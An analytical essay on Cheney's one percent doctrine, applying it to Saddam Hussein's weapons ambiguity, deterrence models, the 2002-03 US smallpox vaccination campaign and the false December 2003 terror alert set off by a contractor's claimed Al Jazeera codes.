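In a passage of *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". A universal one percent doctrine, he writes, would forbid any course of action with a 1% chance of causing significant harm. That would rule out almost everything, possibly including doing nothing, and would probably lead to paralysis.

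A supporter of Cheney can answer that his rule covered only terrorists with nuclear weapons, and that a government could reasonably single out one sudden catastrophe and treat other dangers in the ordinary way. The Volokh Conspiracy similarly defends Cheney against critics who called him inconsistent for ignoring climate change, arguing that a single attack is a different sort of event from damage that builds up over decades.

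Narrowing the rule avoids paralysis only if the response does not create the same kind of danger, and the invasion of Iraq did create it. There was surely at least a 1% chance that an invasion would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction, through looting, unemployed weapons scientists or a final act of revenge by Saddam. An official following the doctrine would have had to treat that as a certainty too. He would then have had reason both to invade and not to invade, and would have had to compare the probabilities after all.

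Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends his own principle, that it makes sense for governments to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss when the harm is enormous and the probability small. Politicians delay precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later. And governments cannot always calculate an expected loss, because they sometimes face uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, rather than risk, where they are known.

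The principle suits August 2001 better than October 2002. Before the September attacks, few people took mass-casualty terrorism seriously enough, and defences against it were easy to postpone. Afterwards, people could easily picture another attack, which made one seem more likely. Psychologists call this habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind the availability heuristic. Postponement was also not much of a danger by October 2002, because the president was already campaigning for action. Only the third ground clearly applied to Iraq, and it applied just as much to the consequences of invading.

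### Waldron on torture and on who pays

Waldron objects to the doctrine on moral grounds. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for the ticking bomb, an imagined case in which a prisoner knows where a nuclear device is and will reveal it only under torture. In practice, interrogators cannot be certain that there is a bomb, that the prisoner knows where it is and that they could reach it in time. Waldron observes in the London Review of Books that they would not need this certainty under Cheney's doctrine. Officials must treat the smallest significant probability as a certainty, so if certainty would justify torture, that probability would too.

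If each of the three conditions independently has a one in four chance of being true, the chance that all of them are is about 1.6%. That meets the doctrine's 1% threshold, yet in more than 98 cases out of 100 the interrogators would be torturing someone who could not help them avert an attack.

A defender of the doctrine can reject the exception by holding that torture is wrong even when the bomb is certain. Such a person can accept Cheney's rule, treat the threat as certain, and still refuse to torture. Waldron would be content with that, since he refuses to engage with ticking-bomb examples himself. But the doctrine appeals to people almost entirely because of the stakes, and it is safe only for those whose moral limits do not depend on them.

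Waldron also criticizes Sunstein, whose book he was reviewing. Instead of simple precaution, Sunstein proposes adding up costs and benefits, but Waldron complains that he says too little about who bears them. Sunstein spends a chapter defending America's refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol because Americans would pay heavily for it while other countries would get most of the benefit. He grants that a country that harms others may owe them something, but Waldron thinks he returns too quickly to simpler matters. Waldron also objects to valuing lives by what people would pay to avoid a risk of death, since the poor can pay less.

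The Iraq war was meant to protect Americans, but most of the dead were Iraqis. In comparing two studies of the war's costs and benefits, Stern and Wiener report values of 6.5 million dollars for an American life and 3.5 million for an Iraqi one, a difference that comes from the two countries' incomes. At the Iraqi value, 30,000 Iraqi deaths count as a cost of 105 billion dollars, compared with 195 billion at the American value.

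## Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about his weapons

Saddam Hussein got rid of his banned weapons twelve years before the United States invaded Iraq to remove them. His government said they were gone but could not prove it, and often behaved as if it had something to hide. Scholars still disagree about how much of that behaviour was deliberate.

### The destruction of 1991

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council made Iraq's right to export oil depend on its disarming. Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and hid the rest, along with its nuclear and biological programmes. That summer, after inspectors began to uncover the nuclear programme, Saddam told his officials to destroy the hidden weapons in secret. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, they did not preserve the documents that could have proved the weapons were destroyed.

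Suppose Iraq had made 1,000 bombs, destroyed 600 in front of inspectors and claimed to have blown up the other 400 in the desert. If the inspectors dug up the remains of 250, the other 150 might have been destroyed or might still be in a warehouse. These figures are invented, but the inspectors faced many calculations like this. More digging would reduce the number of bombs unaccounted for, but probably never to zero, because explosions do not leave a complete set of parts to count.

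Saddam came to see destroying weapons in secret, without UN supervision, as a mistake. FBI agents questioned him after his capture in December 2003, and the National Security Archive's *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009) lists this among the few errors he admitted.

Iraq also kept lying about what it had made. It invented a cover story for Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, and continued to develop the site while inspectors were in the country. Hussein Kamel, an Iraqi official and Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995, which forced Iraq to admit more. He told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons in 1991. This was essentially true, but it made less of an impression than the news that Iraq had concealed the scale of its biological weapons programme for four years.

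Saddam's way of governing made the truth even harder to establish. PBS (2004) reported that his regime took care not to keep written records. Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector who led the Iraq Survey Group in 2004, examined Saddam's motives in *Regime Strategic Intent*, a part of his final report. He noted that finding no weapons of mass destruction in the army's normal structures would not have proved that Iraq had none, because Saddam had always controlled them through a separate chain of command.

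### Why he left the question open

Duelfer explains the ambiguity as a bluff aimed at Iran. Iraq and Iran had fought from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's larger army and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will to keep fighting. He also thought his weapons had kept the American-led coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. After he lost these weapons, he still wanted his neighbours to fear them. In 2004 testimony collected by the Acronym Institute, Duelfer said Saddam had explained the ambiguity as a deliberate deterrent to Iran.

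Saddam gave a similar explanation to George Piro, one of the FBI's few Arabic speakers, who led twenty formal interviews and at least five casual conversations with him in the first half of 2004. In June Saddam told Piro that Iraq could not risk looking weak, especially to Iran. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*, he added that UN inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage.

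These two motives are separate. A ruler who wants Iran to believe he has anthrax must keep people guessing about it. A ruler who fears that inspectors will map his bases and air defences has a reason to keep them out even if he would be happy for everyone to know he has no anthrax.

The evidence that Saddam was bluffing about his weapons to deter Iran is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. He was a prisoner facing trial when he was questioned, and he may have preferred to be remembered as a cunning strategist. Duelfer found no sign that Saddam had ever discussed deception as a policy. The closest evidence in *Regime Strategic Intent* is a remark by his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid that the "better part of war was deceiving", but by Duelfer's own account al-Majid talked colourfully and revealed nothing of substance. Between 1998 and 2003, Iraqi leaders also saw Iran as more of a long-term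 danger than an immediate one.

Saddam's government denied having the weapons in the years before the war, so strictly speaking he was not bluffing. In December 2002 it repeated the denial in a declaration of about 12,000 pages to the UN. But he did leave his own side uncertain. RFE/RL reported that many senior officers did not know until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons. *Even as U.S. Invaded, Hussein Saw Iraqi Unrest as Top Threat* (Gordon and Trainor, 2006) describes how he stunned his commanders three months before the war by telling them that Iraq had none.

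The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) puts more weight on a problem Iraq had created for itself. She argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that after 1991 both denial and confession hurt the regime. Continued denial kept the sanctions in place, but each confession showed that the previous declaration had been false, so inspectors reasonably asked what else Iraq was hiding. Iraq's admissions in 1995 made its account harder to believe, even though it was now more accurate.

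Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to carry out his orders. Braut-Hegghammer treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which a superior struggles to make subordinates do what he wants. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* notes in its summary of a seminar she gave that Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, but officials went on acting as though they had something to hide. They had reason to be afraid, since in a dictatorship an official who finds an old file on nerve gas may be in trouble for handing it over and in worse trouble if inspectors find it first.

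Even Iraq's honest efforts to comply could look like concealment. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured records for the American military, found that in 2002 the United States had learned of Iraqi orders to search a camp for chemical agents and make sure it was free of them. The Iraqis were trying to obey the UN, but American analysts took the orders for concealment, as they would have been ten years earlier.

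The journalist Steve Coll offers a third explanation in *The Achilles Trap* (2024), a history based partly on Saddam's own recordings. In Coll's account, Saddam thought the CIA was so powerful that it must already know he had no weapons. He therefore took the American accusations for a pretext and saw little point in disproving them. Duelfer, by contrast, testified that Iraqi leaders had understood Western views of their programmes far better than the West had understood the programmes themselves.

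The explanations are compatible. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models a country with two enemies, one that would attack it for being weak and one that would attack it for growing strong. In the model, the value of ambiguity depends partly on how good the enemies' intelligence is. If Saddam believed that the CIA knew what weapons he had and Iran did not, fooling Iran would have seemed to carry no risk with Washington.

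Of the three explanations, the cheater's dilemma probably explains the most, because it accounts for Iraq's failure to convince anyone even when Saddam wanted to. The Iran bluff explains why he did not try harder, and Coll's account explains why he was so calm. Saddam thought an American invasion very unlikely and expected at most something like Desert Fox, the four days of bombing in December 1998.

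### When doubt deters

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, use Saddam as an example in a formal model of such behaviour. It has two players, a big power with advanced weapons and a small power that starts without any. The small power's ruler is usually ordinary but may be reckless, meaning that he might share weapons with terrorists. The game then goes as follows:

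1. The big power may send a message, either tough or conciliatory.
2. The ruler decides in secret whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail.
3. He learns the result and decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes.
4. The big power decides whether to attack.

Let a be what the big power gains by attacking an unarmed country, c the extra cost of attacking an armed one, and d the harm it expects if it leaves an armed one alone. Attacking an armed country brings a − c and leaving it alone brings −d, so the big power attacks an armed country only if

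a > c − d.

Doves, for whom a is negative, never attack, and hawks, for whom a is larger than c − d, always do. The governments in between are opportunists, who attack a country if they find it is unarmed but not if they find it is armed.

Inspections therefore give a ruler more reason to arm. If they always reveal the truth, an unarmed ruler can expect an attack from every opportunist, so he tries to arm. If nobody inspects, he has less need of real weapons, because some opportunists hold back in case he might be armed. Baliga and Sjöström borrow the phrase "deterrence by doubt" for this. A ruler who has succeeded in arming also keeps quiet, because showing off his weapons would make him look reckless.

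Whether ambiguity benefits the big power depends on the price of weapons. If they are very expensive, the ruler will not arm even under inspection, so ambiguity has no benefit. If they are cheap, he will probably arm anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether he has. At prices in between, ambiguity discourages so much arming that hawks, doves and opportunists all prefer it to full disclosure. The ruler may not, because opportunists who cannot see his weapons sometimes attack him when he is armed.

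The model fits Saddam's reluctance to advertise his weakness, but its ruler can prove his innocence whenever he likes, and Saddam could not. A ruler without that option is stuck with ambiguity. His chance of being attacked is the same whether he has weapons or not, because nobody can tell the difference, and weapons only help him once a war has started. He should pay for them if

chance of attack > cost ÷ (chance of success × value in a war).

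If a weapons programme costs 1 unit, works half the time and would be worth 8 units in a war, Saddam should start it once he thinks an attack is more than 25% likely. He thought the risk was low and did not rearm, as the model predicts.

The model fits the American side less well. A high probability that Iraq was armed should have deterred an opportunist, but American officials were nearly certain that it was armed and attacked anyway. In the model, they must have been hawks, or have put a high value on d because they thought Saddam was reckless.

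The one percent doctrine has the second effect. Suppose that c is 10, and that an armed ruler does 1 of harm if he is ordinary and 30 if he is reckless. If there is a 1% chance that he is reckless, d is 1.29, and the big power attacks only if the war itself is worth more than 8.71 to it. If its officials treat the 1% as a certainty, d becomes 30, and it attacks even if the war itself would do it almost 20 of harm. Ambiguity might therefore protect a ruler from a government that treats the risk as 1%, but it would provoke one that follows the doctrine.

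### When suspicion is enough

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models how war can break out even when both sides reason well. A weaker state decides whether to build weapons that would shift the balance of power in its favour. A stronger state may or may not detect this, and then decides whether to attack. As the political scientist David Lake explained in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the weapons take time to affect the weaker state's odds in a war. The stronger state therefore has a period in which it can strike first.

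If the stronger state can see everything the weaker one does, there is peace, because the weaker state knows that arming would bring an attack and does not arm. If the stronger state can't see everything, the weaker one may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The stronger state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Arming lowers the weaker state's payoff by 1, finishing the weapons raises it by 10, and a war lowers it by 20. Suppose the stronger state detects a secret programme 10% of the time and attacks only when it does. The weaker state then has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20 if it arms. Its average gain is 7, which is more than the 1 it loses by arming, so it will arm.

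If the stronger state always attacks, arming is a waste of money, so the weaker state does not arm. But then the stronger state has no reason to attack. The only stable outcome therefore lies between always attacking and never attacking. Here the stronger state attacks without evidence six times in seven, which lowers the average gain from arming to 1, the same as its cost. If the detection rate were above 30%, the weaker state would not arm even if it were safe from attacks without evidence, so the stronger state could choose not to attack.

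The stronger state will mix attack and restraint like this only if the probability that its target is secretly arming equals the break-even probability. If a war would do a tenth of the harm it would prevent, that probability is 10%, and nine out of ten countries attacked without evidence are not arming. In their full model, Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective a preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming.

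So a target that cannot prove its innocence may be attacked even though nobody has reasoned badly. On Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro apply this to Iraq, arguing that the United States mainly wanted to stop a suspected nuclear programme that would have shifted power quickly. The Bush administration expected a short, cheap war, which fits their model well because such a war needs less evidence to justify it.

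How well Debs and Monteiro's model fits Iraq depends on why the United States went to war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the scholarship into a security school, which explains the war by fear of weapons and terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. By this division, Debs and Monteiro belong to the security school. If the hegemony school is right, Iraq's weapons decisions mattered much less. Lake had argued that the war should push scholars towards theories of how leaders really behave. Saddam's confidence that nobody would invade counts in his favour, because a ruler who does not expect an attack cannot weigh it in the way the model requires.

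### What disarming could earn

Both models lead to the same problem for the doctrine. Disarming protects a ruler only if it makes an attack less likely. If suspicion alone brings an attack and he cannot dispel it, he gives up his weapons without making himself safer. Other rulers in his position could conclude that disarming would not protect them either.

The doctrine makes suspicion especially hard to dispel. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has weapons, and each round of inspections has a 50% chance of finding them if they exist. It would take six clean rounds to bring his estimate below 10%, and nine to bring it below 1%. This assumes that inspectors would eventually find any weapons if they kept looking. If there were a 5% chance that an armed Iraq had hidden its weapons where inspectors would never search, his estimate could not fall below about 17%, and no number of clean rounds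 would bring it under the doctrine's 1% threshold.

Saddam had other reasons to doubt that disarming would help him. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American Secretary of State, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1* notes that the Iraq Liberation Act made it American policy in 1998 to replace him. Officials who wanted him gone whether or not he disarmed had little to offer him in exchange for his weapons.

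But Iraq was partly responsible for its predicament, which other countries have avoided. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before disclosing in 1993 that it had built them. It then opened its sites and production records to international inspectors, who were able to check its account. Iraq instead hid its programmes, destroyed the evidence and harassed inspectors. Although Saddam no longer had the weapons, Duelfer also concluded that he meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended.

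The best argument against the models' pessimistic conclusions is that the inspectors were making progress in early 2003. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix reported that Iraq had begun to destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq was also digging up a site where it had disposed of bombs in 1991, to show how many it had destroyed. Blix thought the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years. The inspectors left on 18 March, shortly before the bombing began.

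This reply is strongest for nuclear weapons, which require large plants and rare materials that inspectors can look for. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the detection rate was rising and the case for attacking without evidence was weakening. Biological weapons are easier to hide, and a few more months of inspections would not have settled every question about anthrax, but they would have given analysts better estimates at a small fraction of the war's eventual cost.

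Defenders of the invasion reply that Saddam was cooperating only because an army was gathering in Kuwait, and that the army could not wait there indefinitely. They are probably right about his motives, since Duelfer also judged in *Regime Strategic Intent* that little except the prospect of military action could make Saddam pay attention to American policy. But a threat of attack gives a ruler a reason to disarm only if disarming will prevent the attack. An official who has promised to act on a one percent chance cannot offer that assurance, because no inspection that Blix could have finished in a few months would have brought the estimated chance that Iraq had weapons below one percent.

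## The American smallpox vaccination campaign of 2002 and 2003

On 13 December 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq, Bush announced that the United States would vaccinate people against smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, were supposed to hold the virus. Bush said that hostile regimes might have it too, although the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

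Vaccination was a far milder response than war, but it could also cause harm. The vaccine contained live vaccinia, a relative of the smallpox virus that can cause serious illness and spread to other people. In the past, the vaccine had killed about one in a million people who received it. The government had to decide whether to accept a small but almost certain harm to its citizens to protect them from a much larger harm that might never occur.

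### An even chance, on poor information

Smallpox is contagious and kills almost a third of the people it infects. Americans had stopped routine vaccination decades earlier, so the virus could spread widely if released. The press reported that Iraq, North Korea, Russia and France might have undeclared stocks. Iraq had reportedly kept samples from an outbreak in 1971 and 1972.

In their October 2002 estimate, the intelligence agencies judged that there was an even chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme. They had first made this judgment in a December 2001 paper, which included a chart that put the chance at 40 to 60% and rated the quality of the information as "poor". That paper and the body of the October estimate both cautioned that credible evidence was limited, but the estimate's key judgments omitted the caution. *Intelligence Agencies' Analysis of Iraq's Biological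 Weapons Program*, a chapter of the Senate's 2004 report on the intelligence, shows that in September 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought only that it was "possible" Iraq had samples, and did not know whether Iraq was producing the virus. The senators concluded, in findings reproduced by OnTheIssues, that the intelligence they had seen did not support an even chance.

The analysts had so little evidence that when they put the chances at "even", they came close to admitting that they did not know. They were also estimating only the probability that Iraq had a smallpox programme, not the probability of an attack.

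### What Cheney and the health officials wanted

Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination before any attack. He doubted that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough once an outbreak had begun, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the final report of an expert committee that advised the campaign. In HuffPost's *Germ Warfare*, an article highly critical of Cheney's office, the health official Jerome Hauer recalls that the office put more pressure on him when he and his colleagues opposed vaccinating everyone.

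Cheney's position had serious arguments behind it. Scardaville (2002), in *Public Health and National Security Planning*, argued that terrorists look for gaps in a country's defences and that a policy based on public health alone would leave one open. Some senators added that people should be free to choose the vaccine for themselves, rather than have to rely on the government to deliver it during a crisis.

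Most public health officials wanted to vaccinate only the people who would deal with the first cases. In June 2002 the government's advisory committee on immunisation voted unanimously against vaccinating the general public, as Lewis reported in *No mass smallpox vaccination in US*. The committee's chairman, John Modlin, estimated that up to 20,000 health workers would need the vaccine. Officials had told the committee that the risk of an attack was low but not zero, and Modlin acknowledged that the committee could not quantify the risk.

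By October the committee had raised the number of people it recommended vaccinating to 500,000, which the press had already reported as the government's plan. Modlin explained that hospitals did not want to be designated as smallpox hospitals, and that patients would go to the nearest emergency room anyway. In what he called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, about 5,100 hospitals would each vaccinate 100 people, for a total of roughly half a million. Paul Offit, who dissented, felt that "the course was already set". The committee still opposed offering the vaccine to the public.

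D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox and now advised the health department, defended the figure of half a million but opposed mass vaccination. In a radio interview quoted by the blog post *When Bush saved America from Cheney* (2009), he recalled being called to a press conference where mass vaccination was to be announced at Cheney's insistence, but the event was cancelled. He later heard second-hand that Bush had overruled the vice president, which fits the policy that Bush announced.

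### Half a million planned, under forty thousand vaccinated

The civilian plan had three stages:

1. About 500,000 volunteers from hospitals and health departments would take the vaccine within 30 days.
2. Up to 10 million other health workers, police officers and firefighters could then volunteer.
3. From 2004, members of the public who insisted could have a new vaccine, which regulators had not yet approved.

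Civilian vaccination began on 24 January 2003. By 25 July, 38,004 people had received the vaccine, less than 8% of the initial target. By August 2004, the number of people vaccinated per month had fallen to five.

The armed forces did not have this difficulty, because vaccination was compulsory for designated personnel without a medical exemption. They started on the day of Bush's announcement and had vaccinated more than 631,000 people by August 2004. Many troops were also bound for the Middle East, where an Iraqi smallpox weapon would have been a more immediate danger to them than to civilian health workers in the United States.

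In two surveys of civilian health workers in late 2002, 61% and 73% of respondents, mostly emergency department staff, said they were willing to be vaccinated. In *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the Institute of Medicine attributes much of the later reluctance to the government's failure to explain why the vaccine was needed. Volunteers knew that the vaccine carried risks, but nobody could tell them how likely an attack was. The head of one large hospital system said he did not have the evidence to justify vaccinating even a core group of 100, and wondered whether officials were hiding something worse. A Los Angeles Times article, *Smallpox Vaccine Policy Is Bad Science*, called it indefensible to keep the public and experts uninformed.

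Hospitals also feared that staff might pass vaccinia to patients with weak immune systems, and the health secretary expected about a third of hospitals to opt out. Congress did not create a compensation scheme for people injured by the vaccine until April 2003, when the campaign was already faltering. Some workers suspected that the campaign was part of the case for war.

One university hospital system planned its response but decided to vaccinate nobody until a case appeared somewhere in the world, the government reported a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two official laboratories. It could follow this plan by recognising evidence that an attack had become more likely, without estimating how likely it was.

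### The heart cases

In late March 2003, two civilian women and a man in the military programme died of heart attacks within 22 days of vaccination. All three had heart disease or risk factors for it. Weekly civilian vaccinations, which had been between 3,000 and 5,000, fell below 1,500 and never recovered.

The vaccine probably did not cause these deaths. Later analysis found no more fatal heart attacks than one would expect in a group of that size. In 1947, New York vaccinated more than six million people during an outbreak. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) compared death certificates from before and after that campaign and found no increase in cardiac deaths.

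*Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization* gives a rate of 5.5 cases of heart inflammation per 10,000 among the 37,901 civilians vaccinated in 2003, or about 21 people. Most cases were mild and none was fatal, but 43% of the patients went to hospital. Among service members taking the vaccine for the first time, *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis* cites a rate of 16.1 per 100,000, about seven and a half times the rate in comparable unvaccinated personnel. Separately, two expert panels found that several vaccinations given together, including the one for smallpox, might have triggered the death of a 22-year-old reservist.

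Planners had not expected the inflammation. American records from the 1960s came from vaccinating children, and doctors could easily have missed it in them. So both the harms and the benefits of vaccination were uncertain, even though doctors had used smallpox vaccine for two centuries.

### The break-even probabilities

The government never published a probability of attack, but Samuel Bozzette and colleagues calculated how high it would have to be for vaccination to save lives. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2003), they used outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War to estimate how smallpox spreads, then simulated five kinds of release under different policies.

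In each scenario they estimated the deaths if nobody had been vaccinated beforehand, but health workers isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. They also estimated how many people the vaccine itself would kill. Vaccinating health workers across the country in advance would cause 25 deaths, and vaccinating health workers and the public would cause 482. (At the historical death rate, 25 deaths implies a programme of many millions, closer to Bush's second stage than to his first.)

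Vaccinating the public as well as health workers would therefore cause another 457 deaths. Dividing 457 by the deaths expected in an attack gives the lowest probability of an attack at which vaccinating the public could save lives on balance. The true break-even probability is higher, because vaccinating the public would not prevent every death in an attack.

| Type of release | Expected deaths without prior vaccination | Lowest possible break-even for adding the public |
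|---|---|---|
| Escape from a laboratory | 7 | None |
| Infected people spreading the virus | 19 | None |
| Attack on a building | 300 | None |
| Low-impact airport attack | 2,735 | 17% |
| High-impact airport attack | 54,728 | 0.8% |

In the first three scenarios, vaccinating the public in advance would kill more people than it saved even if the attack were certain.

The case for vaccinating health workers was much better, since they would be among the first people exposed. Bozzette and colleagues found that vaccinating them would save lives on balance if the probability of a building attack exceeded 22%, or if that of a high-impact airport attack exceeded 0.2%. These are break-even probabilities, as defined earlier, at which deaths caused by vaccination equal the expected number of deaths it prevents. Since vaccination would cause 25 deaths, the 22% threshold implies that it would save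 about 114 lives in a building attack (25 ÷ 0.22), and the 0.2% threshold implies about 12,500 in a high-impact airport attack.

Suppose the intelligence agencies were right that there was a 50% chance Iraq had a smallpox programme. Vaccinating health workers would be worthwhile if there was more than a 0.4% chance that such a programme would lead to a high-impact airport attack. If the only danger was an attack on a building, the chance would have to be above 44%. An official could reasonably have put the chance of the airport attack above 0.4%, but very few could have put the chance of the building attack above 44%, so the decision depended on how capable the attacker was.

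The one percent doctrine would have led to a worse decision. Even if health workers had already been vaccinated, the high-impact airport attack, the worst in the study, would kill about 42,000 people. An official who treated a 1% chance of that attack as a certainty would expect vaccinating the public to save up to 42,000 lives and cause 457 deaths. At the true odds, even a perfectly effective vaccine would save at most about 420 lives on average, fewer than it would take.

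The model counts only deaths and leaves out illness and money. The Institute of Medicine also records that health officials questioned whether historical outbreaks were a reliable guide to how fast smallpox would spread now. If it spread faster, the thresholds would be lower. Bozzette and colleagues favoured vaccinating health workers unless an attack was very unlikely, and the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely. On these figures, Bush was right to resist mass vaccination, and the plan for health workers was defensible.

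### Vaccine in storage

Buying vaccine is a reversible preparation, because the government can leave it in the freezer if no attack comes, but vaccinating people does harm whether or not the threat is real. In the model, vaccinating everyone in advance causes 482 deaths. If the government waits for an attack before vaccinating everyone, those deaths occur only if the attack happens. At a 1% chance of attack, the expected number of vaccine deaths falls to about five.

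Waiting to vaccinate is practical because smallpox vaccine can still prevent or weaken the disease when given within a few days of exposure. It also requires people who know how to give the vaccine and a supply of it, which the government had largely secured before the campaign began. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Access to Smallpox Vaccine Is Urged* reported in October 2002 that there was enough for every American, partly because scientists had found they could dilute old stocks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expected states to be able to vaccinate up to a million people in the first ten days after an attack.

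Defenders of the campaign argue that it left the country better prepared even though few people took the vaccine. The CDC had trained doctors to recognise smallpox and staff to vaccinate against it, and local health departments had made plans with hospitals. Julie Gerberding, the agency's director, admitted in July 2003 that the CDC could not yet immunise the whole country in ten days, but claimed "enormous progress". A year later Henderson said that emergency workers no longer needed to be vaccinated in advance, because there was enough vaccine for everyone and many cities had become better at responding.

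The Institute of Medicine accepted that the campaign had brought benefits, but found that nobody had measured how prepared the country now was. It criticised the government for never fully explaining the decision to vaccinate, keeping the CDC from speaking with its usual authority, and continuing the campaign without reviewing its assumptions, but it did not judge the decision itself. HealthDay (2005) noted that the committee stopped short of calling the programme a failure, although its chairman, Brian Strom, said that it had damaged the credibility of federal health officials.

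The campaign also created risks of its own. In a March 2003 survey of local health agencies, 79% said that smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood immunisations or cancelled family planning clinics, and one was short of resources during a tuberculosis outbreak. The CDC had estimated that each vaccination would cost $10 to $15, but two associations of health officials later put the average at more than $200. The stockpile and the training might well have been worthwhile, but much of their value did not depend on rushing to vaccinate half a million people in a month.

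The first test came in May and June 2003, when pet prairie dogs infected by imported African rodents spread mpox, then called monkeypox, in the Midwest. Smallpox vaccine also protects against this related virus. Health departments reported 71 cases, and 30 people received the vaccine without severe side effects. Trained vaccinators and regional supplies were ready, as the campaign's defenders would have hoped. But the CDC did not learn of the outbreak for 13 days, which supports Cheney's doubts about relying on a rapid response.

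The stockpile proved less useful in the much larger mpox outbreak of 2022. The United States had more than 100 million doses of ACAM2000, the successor to the vaccine used in 2003, but health officials left nearly all of it in storage because of its side effects. One study had found heart inflammation in about 5.7 of every 1,000 first-time recipients. Officials relied instead on Jynneos, a safer vaccine that the government had helped develop against smallpox. Most of the stockpile's earlier supply of Jynneos had expired, and only a few thousand doses were ready when the outbreak began, so clinics ran short until more arrived. Americans eventually received over a million doses. In September 2024, the United States sent 50,000 more to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mpox was spreading quickly.

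## The cancelled flights of December 2003

On 21 December 2003 Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, raised the national terror alert from yellow to orange and warned of attacks that could "rival or exceed" those of September 2001. Over the next few weeks airlines cancelled almost 30 international flights. Much of the alarm came from Dennis Montgomery, a Nevada contractor who said his software could find secret al-Qaeda messages in the broadcasts of Al Jazeera, the Qatari television network, although the broadcasts contained none.

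The warning came from a third party who was selling a way to detect the threat. Al-Qaeda had not made the threat and may never have known about it.

### From Reno to the White House

Montgomery had a two-year degree in medical technology. He was chief technology officer and part owner of eTreppid Technologies, a small company in Reno that worked on video games and video compression. *Pentagon Conman* (Roston, 2010) describes how a CIA team moved into an unused office there in 2003, fitted special locks and began collecting pages of numbers that Montgomery called his "output". He told the team that Al Jazeera's signal contained hidden bar codes that only he could decode, and that these gave the latitudes and longitudes of targets and sometimes flight numbers and dates.

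The journalist James Risen told the story again in his book *Pay Any Price* (2014), and Montgomery sued him for defamation. Judge Rudolph Contreras's ruling in *Montgomery v. Risen* (2016) summarises Risen's account, in which the output included the letters AF, AA and UA followed by digits. These are the codes of Air France, American Airlines and United, and the CIA thought the strings identified flights that al-Qaeda meant to attack.

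In Risen's account, the claim then rose quickly:

1. Montgomery's contacts were in the Directorate of Science and Technology, the CIA's technical branch. Its chief, Donald Kerr, believed him.
2. Kerr persuaded Tenet, the CIA's director, to take the information seriously.
3. In December Tenet took Bush a warning about flights from France, Britain and Mexico.
4. Bush ordered the flights grounded.

Most of the officials who acted on the warning did not know its source. Roston said in Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* that perhaps a handful of people at the CIA knew about Montgomery, and a slightly larger group knew that the messages supposedly came from Al Jazeera. On 4 January 2004 a senior CIA official flew to Reno and promised in writing that the government would not reveal eTreppid's name or take its technology.

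The agency's leaders eventually made the directorate brief small groups from other branches. Some experienced officers were furious. One former counterterrorism official told Roston that he had asked for the algorithms, did not get them, and was told to shut up. The scheme would also have made little sense for al-Qaeda, because somebody at Al Jazeera would have had to insert the codes and every terrorist would have needed a decoder. After the story came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists, Steganography, and False Alarms*, called the idea ludicrous because terrorists had many more efficient ways to communicate anonymously.

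### Grounding airliners and shooting them down

*Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003* (Myers and Roston, 2005) was the first report to expose the false basis for the alert, though it did not name Montgomery. In it, Ridge confirmed that there had been no secret messages and no evidence of an active plot against aviation at the time, but he defended the alert. He called the analysis "bizarre, unique, unorthodox, unprecedented", but suggested that this was perhaps a reason to worry about it. He had wondered whether it was credible, but given other intelligence and an attack in Saudi Arabia, he said, "we could not set it aside". Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, who chaired daily meetings about the threat, told Roston that she had relied on technical experts to say whether the codes were feasible, and that she did not regret acting.

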